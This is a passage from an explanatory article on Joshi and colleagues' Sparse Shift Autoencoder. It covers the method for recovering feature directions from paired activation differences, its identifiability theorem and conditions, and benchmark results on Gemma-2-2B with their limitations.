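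x̃ − x = A(s̃ − s)

and every feature with the same value in both inputs cancels. The autoencoder has a linear encoder and a linear decoder, and a constraint keeps its codes sparse, so that each difference uses few features.

Joshi and colleagues prove that this method recovers the directions of the features that vary within pairs, up to order, sign and scale. Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The network represents features linearly.
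2. The directions of the varying features are linearly independent, so there can be at most d of them. The network may have many more features that stay fixed within each pair.
3. The differences between pairs cover every combination of the varying features, in the sense that they span the whole space.
4. For each varying feature, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the others. When several features change at once, the sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

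The fourth condition still allows several features to change in every pair. With three features, it holds if the first and second change in some pairs, the second and third in others, and the first and third in others. It fails if the first and second always change together.

The proof first shows that perfect reconstruction determines the dictionary up to an unknown invertible matrix. It then shows that, under the fourth condition, any matrix that mixes features increases the average number of non-zero entries in the code, so the sparsest solution is the correct one. The requirement for continuous changes rules out cases like the earlier false dictionary with (5, 3) in place of (3, 1), which used one fewer non-zero entry only because both features always had the same strength when active.

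Unlike ICA, the theorem allows features to be correlated, as long as they sometimes change separately. The proof uses a count of non-zero entries, but Joshi and colleagues replace this count with an L1 constraint in training, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the trained autoencoders.

They tested the method on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and scored it by the mean correlation coefficient between learned features and concept labels. The middle column of the table gives the best score among four ordinary sparse autoencoders. The linear probes had access to the labels.

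| Data | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The largest improvement was on correlated concepts, where the theory predicts an advantage over methods that mix them. The gains were much smaller on the four realistic datasets. The biography score had a standard deviation of 0.21, so the lead on that score is uncertain.

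The learned directions also transferred to new words. A direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, worked on words for household objects. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on this test.

The theorem requires one hidden unit per varying feature, but the number of varying features is unknown for real text, so Joshi and colleagues used as many units as the activation had dimensions. When they used more units than there were varying features, the correlation with true concepts fell substantially, but the directions became better at changing activations as intended. This makes it harder to attribute good steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction) to accurate recovery of features.

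Pairing prompts at random adds no information, because the distribution of differences between independently chosen inputs follows entirely from the distribution of single activations. It also makes the data less sparse. A feature that is active on 10% of inputs, with varying strength, changes in 19% of random pairs. To gain new information, researchers need pairs that share features by design, such as two versions of the same sentence. The experiments used datasets with deliberately contrasting texts, although Joshi and colleagues suggest that any two prompts could be paired at random.
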